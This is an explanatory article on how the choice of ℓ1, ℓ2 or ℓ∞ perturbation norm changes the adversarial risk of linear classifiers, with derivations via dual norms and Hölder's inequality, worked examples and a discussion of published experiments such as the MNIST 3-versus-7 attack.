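# How the perturbation norm changes adversarial risk in linear classifiers

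## What is adversarial risk, and what does a perturbation norm measure?

Adversarial risk is the probability that a classifier errs on an input after an adversary has changed that input by a limited amount. A perturbation norm measures the size of the change, and the adversary may make any change whose size is at most a fixed budget, ε. For example, a spammer may reword a message until a filter lets it through, and researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier labels it differently.

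### Linear classifiers and their margins

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the counts of d words in an email or the brightness of d pixels. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and an offset b, and predicts the sign of the total, w·x + b. The inputs for which the total is zero form the decision hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d − 1 (a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3). The weight vector w is perpendicular to this hyperplane.

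Such rules are simple but have practical uses. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, cite the SpamAssassin mail filter, which used one, and phones and embedded devices, where low memory use and short processing time are important.

For an example with true label y, the margin is y(w·x + b). It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Its size means little by itself, because doubling w and b doubles every margin without changing any prediction. An attacker can overcome a margin of 3 with a smaller perturbation when the weights are larger, and the right way to measure the size of the weights depends on the attack.

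### Standard risk, adversarial risk and boundary error

The standard risk of a classifier is its probability of error on a fresh, unperturbed example. Adversarial risk asks for more. It is the probability that some perturbation δ of size at most ε makes the classifier wrong at x + δ:

adversarial risk = P( there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and y(w·(x + δ) + b) ≤ 0 ).

The adversary chooses δ after seeing the test point, as *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) explains, so each example can receive its own perturbation. This makes the adversary much more dangerous than random noise of the same size, which mostly moves the point in directions that do not affect the classifier's output. The definition also holds y fixed, assuming that a small enough perturbation does not change the true class.

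A perturbation of zero is always within budget, so an example that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards adversarial risk as well. Adversarial risk can therefore never be lower than standard risk. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the excess the name boundary error: the probability that the classifier is right about an example but lies within the adversary's reach of being wrong. Hence the identity

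adversarial risk = standard risk + boundary error.

Some papers call standard risk "natural error", adversarial risk "robust error", and boundary error "boundary risk", but the three quantities are related in the same way.

Standard and adversarial risk can differ by as much as 100 percentage points, as a toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows. Inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has a standard risk of zero. Yet every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its adversarial risk is 100%, all of it boundary error. A rule that always answers +1 is useless as a classifier, but it has the lower adversarial risk. Its standard and adversarial risks are both 50%, since no perturbation can change its answer. The example is an extreme case, because no linear classifier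 can follow stripes, but it explains why robustness researchers report standard risk and boundary error separately, since a defence can lower boundary error while raising standard risk.

### The ℓq norms

For any q of at least 1, the ℓq norm of a perturbation is

‖δ‖_q = (|δ₁|^q + … + |δ_d|^q)^(1/q).

The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. As q grows, the largest entry dominates the ℓq norm, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. The perturbation (3, −4) has size 7 in ℓ1, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞.

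The restriction to q ≥ 1 is needed because a norm must obey the triangle inequality, which means the size of the sum of two changes is never larger than the sum of their sizes. With q = 1/2, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum has size 4. Papers on attacks also use the term "ℓ0 norm" for the number of coordinates changed. This is not a norm either, because doubling a perturbation must double its norm, but it leaves the count unchanged.

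All perturbations of size at most ε together make up the ball of radius ε, and in two dimensions one can draw it. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, at distance ε from the centre. The ℓ2 ball is a disc. The ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes and corners at (±ε, ±ε). For q between 1 and 2 the diamond bulges towards the disc, and beyond 2 the disc swells towards the square. The corners are worth remembering: at a corner of the diamond the whole budget has gone into one coordinate, while at a corner of the square both coordinates have moved by the full ε. (For equal ε the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, though nothing obliges anyone to give the three attacks equal budgets.)

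Each norm reflects an assumption about which changes the adversary wants to avoid. An ℓ1 bound limits the total change across all features but lets the adversary put all of it into one feature. Demontis and colleagues use it for spam, where the sender wants to alter as few words as possible, and call the result a sparse attack. On an image, this attack looks like salt-and-pepper noise.

A bound on the ℓ2 norm limits a perturbation's energy, which is the sum of its squared changes. Squaring gives large changes disproportionately more weight than small ones. Ten changes of 0.1 have an ℓ2 norm of about 0.32, while a single change of 1 has a norm of 1, although the total change is the same. Attacks under this norm tend to change many pixels slightly, which makes the picture look a little blurred.

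An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every coordinate change by up to ε at once. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* that, for images, this reflects the belief that two pictures whose pixels differ only slightly should have the same label. It makes much less sense for word counts in an email, which can change only by whole numbers.

An ℓ1 budget permits a large change to one coordinate but does not require it. ℓ1 attacks are often called sparse, which describes the attacks people tend to run rather than the norm's definition. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, took three standard ℓ1 attacks on image networks and capped how far any single coordinate could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of at most 32/255 of the brightness range preserved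 a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median peak change fell by 80%. Those were deep networks without special defences, and results were more mixed for networks trained to resist attacks.

None of these norms measures what a person would notice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as imperfect models of human perception that are useful because they define the threat explicitly enough for mathematics.

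### A model of the data, and two ways to train

To compute a risk one needs a distribution for the examples. The usual choice is the Gaussian mixture model. Nature first draws a label y, then places the input at yμ plus Gaussian noise, so that the two classes form two clouds centred at +μ and −μ. The noise may be stronger in some directions than in others; in the simplest version it is independent across coordinates, with variance 1 in each. If b = 0, the margin of a random example is then itself Gaussian, with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and

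standard risk = Φ(−w·μ / ‖w‖₂),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Some papers, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) among them, use a different model in which all inputs come from one Gaussian cloud and a hidden "teacher" vector determines the labels, possibly with noise.

In either model the learner does not know the true vector and must work from n training examples in d dimensions. Minimising the number of training errors directly is computationally intractable in general, so standard training minimises a smoother loss ℓ that decreases as the margin grows, for instance log(1 + e^(−margin)). Adversarial training changes one thing. It replaces the loss on each training example by the worst loss that an allowed perturbation could produce:

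minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) ).

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, describe adversarial training as imitation, in which the learner perturbs clean data the way a future adversary might. Many versions add a regulariser, a penalty on the size of w. The perturbation and the penalty are each measured with a norm, and the two norms can differ.

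How well a trained classifier performs depends on the sample ratio α = n/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features. Theorists often let n and d grow together with α fixed, because the random fluctuations then average out and the classifier's risks converge to fixed values. This limit suits modern problems, where the number of features may be close to or greater than the number of examples, better than the textbook limit in which n grows while d stays fixed.

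### Why study linear classifiers at all

The inner maximum in adversarial training is hard to compute for a deep network because it has no closed form, and attack programs can only search for it by following gradients. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the smallest successful perturbation a program finds is only an upper bound on the smallest one that exists, so a high robustness score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. For a linear classifier, the maximum can be calculated exactly. The score at x + δ is (w·x + b) + w·δ, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ whatever x is. It flips the prediction when w·δ has the opposite sign to the original score and is larger in absolute value (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*). The largest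 reduction in the margin that an adversary can achieve is ε times the dual norm of w, which depends only on the weights and q. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi substitute this into the training problem, which removes the inner maximum. One can then change only the norm and calculate the effect exactly.

### Safe in one norm, fragile in another

One example is a Gaussian mixture with d = 10,000 coordinates, unit noise in each, and class centres at +0.03 and −0.03 in every coordinate. Guessing the label from the sign of a single coordinate succeeds only about 51% of the time. A linear classifier that gives every coordinate a weight of 0.01 combines the weak evidence from all 10,000. Its mean margin is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3 and the margin's standard deviation is 1, so its standard risk is about 0.13%.

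If an adversary shifts one coordinate by 1 towards the other class, more than thirty times the distance from a class centre to zero in that coordinate, the margin drops by 0.01. No other perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of at most 1 lowers the margin more, so adversarial risk stays at about 0.14% under that budget. An ℓ2 budget of 1 lets the adversary reduce the margin by 1, which raises the risk to 2.3%. With an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.03, the adversary can move every coordinate by 0.03 towards the other class. The 10,000 small losses add up to 3, which reduces the mean margin to zero and raises adversarial risk to 50%. Nearly all of that risk is boundary error, caused by perturbations too small to notice against the noise in any one coordinate.

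| Attack norm | Budget ε | Largest loss of margin | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.14% |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 2.3% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 3 | 50% |

This contrast is partly due to units. A shift of 0.03 in each of 10,000 coordinates has a Euclidean length of 3, so the ℓ∞ adversary in the example makes a longer shift than the ℓ2 adversary is allowed. But units don't explain all of it, because the order of the classifiers also changes, and a change of units would affect them all alike and leave their order the same.

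The clearest current evidence that the choice of norm can change which classifier is more robust comes from deep networks. Scionis and colleagues evaluated 30 defended image classifiers under several norms. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, one of the best defences against ℓ∞ attacks classified 67.8% of images correctly under such an attack at the benchmark's usual budget, but only 10.3% under an ℓ1 attack. Another network, trained against ℓ1 attacks, classified 35.5% correctly under ℓ∞ and 52.0% under ℓ1. Networks differ in architecture, training data and much else, any of which might contribute to such a reversal. Two linear classifiers evaluated on the same data differ only in w and b, so if the reversal occurs there too, its cause must lie in the weights.

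## Why does the dual norm decide whether an attack succeeds?

A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ whatever the input, so an adversary with budget ε always tries to make y w·δ as negative as possible while keeping ‖δ‖_q ≤ ε. An ℓq ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, so reversing the signs of the solution for one label gives the solution for the other. It is therefore enough to find the maximum of w·δ over the ball.

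By definition, the dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ over perturbations δ of size at most 1. The most a perturbation of size ε can lower the margin is therefore ε times the dual norm. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) proves this in two lines by taking a vector of size 1 that attains the maximum and scaling it to size ε. The proof works for any norm but doesn't show how to calculate the dual norm. For an ℓq attack, Hölder's inequality shows that the dual norm is the ℓq* norm, where 1/q + 1/q* = 1.

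### From Hölder's inequality to the worst perturbation

Hölder's inequality is

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q* ‖δ‖_q.

For q strictly between 1 and ∞, the proof starts from Young's inequality, which holds for any two numbers a and b that are not negative:

ab ≤ a^q/q + b^q*/q*, with equality exactly when a^q = b^q*.

(It follows from the concavity of the logarithm.) Divide δ by its ℓq norm and w by its ℓq* norm, so that both have size 1. Then apply Young's inequality to each coordinate, with a = |δ_i| and b = |w_i|, and add up the results:

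Σ |w_i||δ_i| ≤ (1/q) Σ |δ_i|^q + (1/q*) Σ |w_i|^q* = 1/q + 1/q* = 1.

Multiplying by the two original sizes gives Hölder's inequality.

Equality requires that the products w_i δ_i never have opposite signs, since they would partly cancel, and that |δ_i|^q is proportional to |w_i|^q* across the coordinates. An adversary can arrange both. The second condition makes |δ_i| proportional to |w_i|^(q*/q), and the exponent q*/q equals q* − 1. Spending the whole budget, and pushing against the label, the adversary arrives at

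δ_i = −y ε sign(w_i) |w_i|^(q*−1) / ‖w‖_q*^(q*−1).

Putting this into y w·δ gives −ε Σ|w_i|^q* / ‖w‖_q*^(q*−1), which is −ε‖w‖_q*. So the smallest margin that the adversary can produce, the robust margin, is

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q*,

and the example survives every allowed perturbation if and only if y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖_q*.

Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) state the condition from the attacker's side. For a classifier without an offset, a perturbation that flips the prediction exists if and only if ε‖w‖_q* ≥ |w·x|. The two conditions agree on every example that the classifier gets right. If the two sides are equal, the perturbed input lands on the hyperplane, and whether that counts as an error is a matter of convention. Attack programs avoid this case by overshooting slightly. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure it crosses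 the hyperplane.

### What the worst perturbation looks like in each norm

For ℓ2, q* is also 2 and the exponent q* − 1 is 1, so the worst perturbation is −yεw/‖w‖₂, a step of length ε perpendicular to the hyperplane. A component parallel to the hyperplane would add length without changing the score. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) therefore checks only two perturbations per input, along w and against it, to decide whether an ℓ2 attack exists.

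For ℓ∞, q* is 1 and the exponent is 0, so the perturbation depends on the sign of each weight but not its size: δ_i = −yε sign(w_i). Every coordinate with a non-zero weight moves by the full ε, however small its weight, and lowers the margin by ε|w_i|, for a total of ε‖w‖₁. This maximum also follows without Hölder's inequality, because no coordinate can move further than ε. Moving coordinates with zero weight has no effect, so the worst perturbation need not be unique. The fast gradient sign method, an attack on neural networks, moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the loss gradient's sign. In a linear classifier that gradient is a negative multiple of yw, so for ℓ∞ the method finds the worst perturbation in one step.

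For ℓ1, q* is infinite and the general formula does not apply directly. Each unit of change to coordinate i moves the score by |w_i|, so the adversary does best by putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. This lowers the margin by ε max|w_i| = ε‖w‖_∞. The general formula approaches this value as q falls towards 1, because the powers of the smaller weights become negligible next to the power of the largest.

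If several weights tie for largest, the adversary can split an ℓ1 budget among them in any proportion. In the earlier classifier with 10,000 equal weights, spreading the budget over every coordinate works as well as putting it all on one. Near-ties may partly explain how Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat could cap the change to each pixel and still keep most of the success of ℓ1 attacks, though other explanations are possible in deep networks.

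For an intermediate norm such as q = 3, q* is 3/2 and the attack changes each coordinate in proportion to the square root of its weight's magnitude. A coordinate with 16 times the weight of another therefore moves only 4 times as far.

### An example by hand

For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (3, 4, 0) and bias b = −4, and the input x = (2, 1, 5) has label +1. The margin is 6 + 4 + 0 − 4 = 6. For each norm, the adversary can perturb x by at most ε = 1.

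| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Margin afterwards | Smallest budget that reaches the hyperplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4, 0) = 4 | (0, −1, 0) | 2 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 1 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| ℓ3 | (3^1.5 + 4^1.5)^(2/3) ≈ 5.58 | (−0.73, −0.85, 0) | 0.42 | 6/5.58 ≈ 1.07 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |

Only the ℓ∞ attack succeeds. The third coordinate of the input is the largest, but its weight is zero, so no adversary gains anything by changing it.

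An attack designed for one norm lowers the margin by less than the budget allows under another. Suppose the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 1 but moves directly against w, which is the best direction for ℓ2. The longest such step within the budget is (−0.75, −1, 0), which lowers the margin by 6.25, while the sign attack lowers it by 7. Both attacks flip this example, but only the sign attack would flip one with a margin of 6.5. Under an ℓ1 budget of 1, a step against w lowers the margin by 25/7, about 3.57, while changing only the second coordinate lowers it by 4.

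Doubling the weights and the offset gives w = (6, 8, 0) and b = −8. This doubles the margin to 12 and the dual norms to 8, 10 and 14 for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The last column of the table and the worst perturbations do not change. Multiplying w and b by any c > 0 multiplies both sides of the condition y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖_q* by c, so it does not affect whether the condition holds. Since a small c can make any dual norm small, a small dual norm indicates robustness only if it is small relative to the margins.

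Changing the units of the inputs can change whether an attack succeeds. Converting the first feature from metres to centimetres reduces its weight from 3 to 0.03 and leaves all predictions the same. But the ℓ1 norm of w drops from 7 to 4.03, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 1 now fails because it can move the first feature by only a centimetre. To allow the same attacks as before, a user must give each feature its own limit, so the attack set is no longer an ℓq ball.

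### The distance to the hyperplane

The smallest budget with which an adversary can reach the hyperplane is the distance from x to the hyperplane, measured in the attack norm:

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q*.

Any perturbation δ that moves x onto the hyperplane satisfies w·δ = −(w·x + b). By Hölder's inequality, |w·x + b| ≤ ‖w‖_q* ‖δ‖_q, so ‖δ‖_q must be at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q*. The worst perturbation, scaled to this norm, reaches the hyperplane, so this is the smallest budget that is enough.

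In two dimensions, we can picture a ball growing around x until it touches the decision boundary, which is a line. An ℓ2 disc touches the line at the foot of the perpendicular from x. An ℓ1 diamond normally touches it at a corner, where only one coordinate has changed. An ℓ∞ square also normally touches it at a corner, but one where both coordinates have changed by the same amount.

The formula was used in linear classification well before anyone used it to study adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, a report published as a journal article in 1999, looked for the plane that separates two sets of points with the smallest total distance from the misclassified points to the plane. Earlier methods had minimised substitutes for that distance, but Mangasarian used an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. Audet, Hansen and colleagues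 (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, remark that others had derived the distance formula in different settings, and that Mangasarian appears to have been the first to use it for linear discrimination.

Mangasarian's problem fixes the scale of w by setting ‖w‖_q* = 1, which rules out the trivial solution w = 0 and makes |w·x + b| the distance from x to the hyperplane. The shape of the dual ball also determines how hard the problem is. For ℓ1 distances, the constraint is max|w_i| = 1, so at least one weight equals 1 or −1. One can solve a linear program for each of the 2d possibilities and keep the best solution. For every other q, including ∞, Mangasarian found that a related decision problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all instances.

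Support vector machines, which maximize the gap between two classes, use the same distance. The gap lies between the planes w·x + b = 1 and w·x + b = −1. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018), citing Mangasarian, points out that its width is 2/‖w‖_q* under ℓq distance. Most users know only the Euclidean case, where the distinction between the norm and its dual is easy to miss because the two are equal.

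### The worst-case loss in closed form

A loss that decreases with the margin is largest where the margin is smallest. The perturbation that minimises the margin therefore also maximises the loss, and the inner maximum of adversarial training becomes

max over ‖δ‖_q ≤ ε of ℓ( y(w·(x + δ) + b) ) = ℓ( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q* ).

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) credits Yin and colleagues (2019) with replacing the largest loss with the loss at the smallest margin. For the logistic loss and an ℓ∞ attack on a classifier without an offset, this gives log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), the objective in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026). The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), becomes max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q*). In the example above, the logistic loss rises from about 0.002 before any attack to 0.13 under the ℓ1 attack, 0.31 under ℓ2 and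 1.31 under ℓ∞. Doubling w and b does not change whether an attack succeeds, but it does change these losses, raising the one under ℓ∞ to 2.13.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi state the identity for convex, decreasing losses, but it holds for any decreasing loss. Convexity helps with training. The robust margin is a concave function of w and b, and applying a convex, decreasing loss to a concave function gives a convex function, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

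The formula also applies to the last layer of a neural network when that layer is linear and the adversary perturbs its inputs, as in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026). It does not apply when the adversary perturbs the image, because the earlier layers are not linear and the set of inputs that reach the last layer is no longer a norm ball.

In regression, squared error is not monotone, because a prediction can be too high or too low, so the adversary needs to be able to push the score either way. For ℓ2 attacks, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) notes that w·δ can take any value from −ε‖w‖₂ to ε‖w‖₂. The same is true for any other attack norm, with the dual norm ‖w‖_q* in place of ‖w‖₂, since the adversary can reverse the worst perturbation or use only a fraction of it. The worst case adds ε‖w‖_q* to the absolute error,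 so the squared loss becomes (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_q*)². *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) stresses that this formula holds for every dual pair, including ℓ1 with ℓ∞.

Counting errors also amounts to using a loss, one that equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. Because it never increases with the margin, the identity covers it, and

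adversarial risk = P( y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖_q* ).

For the Gaussian mixture with unit noise and b = 0, the earlier formula for standard risk gains one term:

adversarial risk = Φ( (ε‖w‖_q* − w·μ) / ‖w‖₂ ).

The noise contributes the ℓ2 norm of w whatever the attack, while the adversary contributes the ℓq* norm. Under an ℓ2 attack the two norms cancel and the formula reduces to Φ(ε − w·μ/‖w‖₂), the unit-noise case of a result by Shi and Ding. Every such classifier then loses ε, whatever its weights. Under any other norm the loss is ε‖w‖_q*/‖w‖₂, which depends on how the weights are spread over the coordinates.

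### Several classes

A linear classifier for more than two classes has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each class k, and predicts the class with the highest score w_k·x + b_k. To make class k overtake the true class y, the adversary must bring the gap between their scores,

(w_y − w_k)·x + b_y − b_k,

down to zero. This is the two-class problem again, with the difference w_y − w_k in place of w. The largest reduction in the gap is ε‖w_y − w_k‖_q*. The norms of the individual weight vectors do not matter, since adding the same vector to all of them changes no prediction.

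An attack succeeds if any one rival class wins, so the example survives only if its gap to every rival k exceeds ε‖w_y − w_k‖_q*. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary is the minimum, over all rivals, of the gap divided by the dual norm of w_y − w_k. The inputs assigned to class y form a polyhedron, and the adversary leaves through its nearest face. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018), a paper on optimisation under uncertainty, proves for any norm that the distance to a union of half-spaces is the smallest of the distances to each. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the same calculation to attack deep networks. They replace the network with a linear approximation at the current input, step to the nearest face, and repeat until the label changes. The first step gives the exact answer on a linear classifier, but the procedure is not guaranteed to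 find the smallest perturbation on a deep network.

TheNEAREST competing class can change with the perturbation norm. Suppose that class A scores 6 points below the true class, with a weight difference of (3, 4, 0), and class B scores 6.5 points below it, with a weight difference of (5, 0, 0). The distance to each class's decision boundary is the score gap divided by the dual norm of the weight difference. B is at distance 1.3 in every ℓp norm, because every dual norm of its weight difference is 5. A is at distance 1.5 in ℓ1, 1.2 in ℓ2 and 0.86 in ℓ∞. An ℓ1 adversary should therefore target B, although A has the higher score, while an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversary should target A.

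The closed form for the worst-case loss does not extend directly to several classes. The usual loss there, cross-entropy, depends on all the gaps at once, and the perturbation that most reduces one gap may reduce another less or even widen it. Reducing every gap by its own maximum, ε‖w_y − w_k‖_q*, still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With two classes, the bound is exact because there is only one gap.

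## Is an ℓ∞ attack stronger than an ℓ2 attack?

An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε can lower a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, and an ℓ2 adversary with the same budget can lower it by ε‖w‖₂. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm, so at equal budgets the ℓ∞ attack is always at least as strong. But equal budgets do not make the attacks comparable, because the ℓ∞ adversary can change the input much more. On an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the adversary change every pixel by 0.1, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 lets it change only one pixel by 0.1, or a hundred pixels by 0.01 each. Researchers have therefore paired ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets in several other ways, some of which make the ℓ2 attack stronger.

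### Equal budgets

At equal ε, the ℓq balls are nested in any dimension and for every q, not only for the diamond, the disc and the square. Suppose a perturbation has an ℓq norm of 1. None of its entries can exceed 1 in absolute value, so raising those absolute values to a power s higher than q, instead of to q, cannot increase them. The sum of the powers is then at most 1, and so is the ℓs norm. Every perturbation within an ℓq budget is therefore also within an equal ℓs budget, so for any classifier, linear or not, adversarial risk at a fixed ε never falls as q rises.

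*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) concludes that a classifier that withstands ℓ∞ attacks of size ε also withstands every other ℓq attack of size ε, so one test covers them all. Failing the ℓ∞ test is much less informative, because in high dimensions a classifier can fail it and still resist ℓ2 attacks many times larger.

The nesting reverses if the ℓ2 budget is large enough. An ℓ∞ perturbation reaches its maximum Euclidean length, ε√d, when all d coordinates move by the full ε. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of ε√d can therefore make every change the ℓ∞ adversary can, and many others. If the ℓ2 budget is between ε and ε√d, neither ball contains the other, and which attack is stronger depends on the classifier.

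### Converting one budget into another

Two attacks on a linear classifier are equally strong when they lower the margin by the same amount. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ this means ε₂‖w‖₂ = ε_∞‖w‖₁, or

ε₂ = ε_∞ × ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂.

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all the weights have the same absolute value. If k weights are equal in size and the rest are zero, the ratio is √k, so its square is a rough count of the weights that matter. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) uses the general form of these bounds, ‖w‖_s ≤ ‖w‖_q ≤ d^(1/q − 1/s) ‖w‖_s for q smaller than s.

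For example, a 28 by 28 pixel image has d = 784 and √d = 28. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the equivalent ℓ2 budget is 0.1 for a classifier that uses a single pixel, 1 for one that weights 100 pixels equally and ignores the rest, and 2.8 for one that weights all pixels equally. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, the average absolute weight is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The ratio of the weights' ℓ1 norm to their ℓ2 norm is then about 0.80 × 28 ≈ 22, and the equivalent ℓ2 budget is about 2.2.

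The same method converts an ℓ∞ budget into an ℓ1 budget by multiplying it by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖_∞. This ratio ranges from 1 to d, so the equivalent ℓ1 budget lies between 0.1 and 78.4. For Gaussian weights the equivalent budget is about 18, because the largest of 784 such weights is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero.

Learned weights can come close to the Gaussian case. Ribeiro and Schön studied linear regression with more features than training examples, where many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and the usual choice is the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Without noise, this choice is the projection of the true weights onto a random subspace. In simulations of such projections, they found a ratio of about 0.8√d, which agrees with the Gaussian value of √(2/π) × √d. They left the general statement as a conjecture. It applies to data with no preferred directions, but real images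 have them. For instance, pixels near the border are almost always blank, and a classifier may give them weights close to zero.

### One curve for every norm

A single budget ε gives only one value of the adversarial risk. Göpfert and colleagues proposed plotting the risk against ε, which they called a robustness curve. They proved that for a linear classifier the curves for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are the same curve, stretched or compressed along the ε axis.

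The proof uses only the formula for the distance to the hyperplane. The dual norm in its denominator is the same for every example, so changing the attack norm multiplies all distances by one constant, and examples still fail in the same order as the budget grows. For the earlier classifier with w = (3, 4, 0), an ℓ1 budget of 1.5 produces the same errors as an ℓ2 budget of 1.2 or an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.86, on any dataset.

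For a single linear classifier, which norm gives the stronger attack therefore depends on how the two budgets are scaled. Dividing the ℓ∞ budget by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ turns the ℓ∞ curve into the ℓ2 curve.

Nonlinear classifiers behave differently, as Göpfert and colleagues showed with a rule that predicts the sign of x₁² − x₂. Its decision boundary is a parabola. They placed data at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary but at varying ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. A two-point example shows the effect. The point (0, −1) lies directly below the parabola's vertex, at a distance of 1 from the parabola in all three norms. From (1.21, −0.46), the nearest point of the parabola lies diagonally up and to the left, at a distance of 1.41 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.71 in ℓ∞. If half the examples are at each point, the ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 100% at ε = 1. The ℓ∞ curve rises to 50% at 0.71 and to 100% at 1, so rescaling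 ε cannot turn one curve into the other.

The perpendicular to a curved boundary changes direction from place to place, so the ratio between distances to the boundary in different norms changes too. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that linear classifiers are not enough for understanding adversarial robustness in general, because they hide some of the effects of changing the norm. They also built a distribution on which the same parabola gives almost identical risk curves in all three norms, so a curved boundary can produce these effects but doesn't always.

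### The test on threes and sevens

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known demonstration of an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of that size, the error rate rose to 99%.

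A change of 0.25 per pixel is clearly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST images are nearly binary, with each pixel representing either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read digits altered this much. For ordinary photographs they proposed a much stricter standard, that a classifier should not respond to differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image does not record them.

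One explanation for the ℓ∞ attack's strength is the dimension of the input. If a classifier has d inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the attack shifts the score by εmd, which grows in proportion to d while the largest change to any input stays at ε. This is correct, but it leaves out that the score itself may also grow. Suppose someone enlarges the digit images so that each pixel becomes k identical pixels with the same weight, and scales the offset to match. The score and the ℓ1 norm of the weights both grow by a factor of k, so the ℓ∞ distance to the hyperplane does not change. The ℓ2 norm grows only by a factor of √k, so the ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of √k. More pixels therefore do not by themselves make a classifier easier to attack in ℓ∞. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) similarly reports that enlarging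 MNIST images did not affect how visible the adversarial perturbations were.

The 99% figure also depends heavily on the training method. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) repeated the test at the same budget. They started from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and trained with a penalty on the ℓ2 norm of the weights. The error rate under attack fell from 99% to 59%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose from 1.6% to 4%.

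Galloway and colleagues consider neither figure informative by itself. With an extreme penalty on the ℓ1 norm, they reduced the error under attack to 25%, but they doubted that the resulting classifier would be robust in other respects. They recommend reporting how accuracy declines over the whole range of budgets, and Göpfert and colleagues proposed something similar a year later. For a linear classifier, only one norm's curve has to be measured, because the curves for the other norms can be calculated from it and the dual norms of w.

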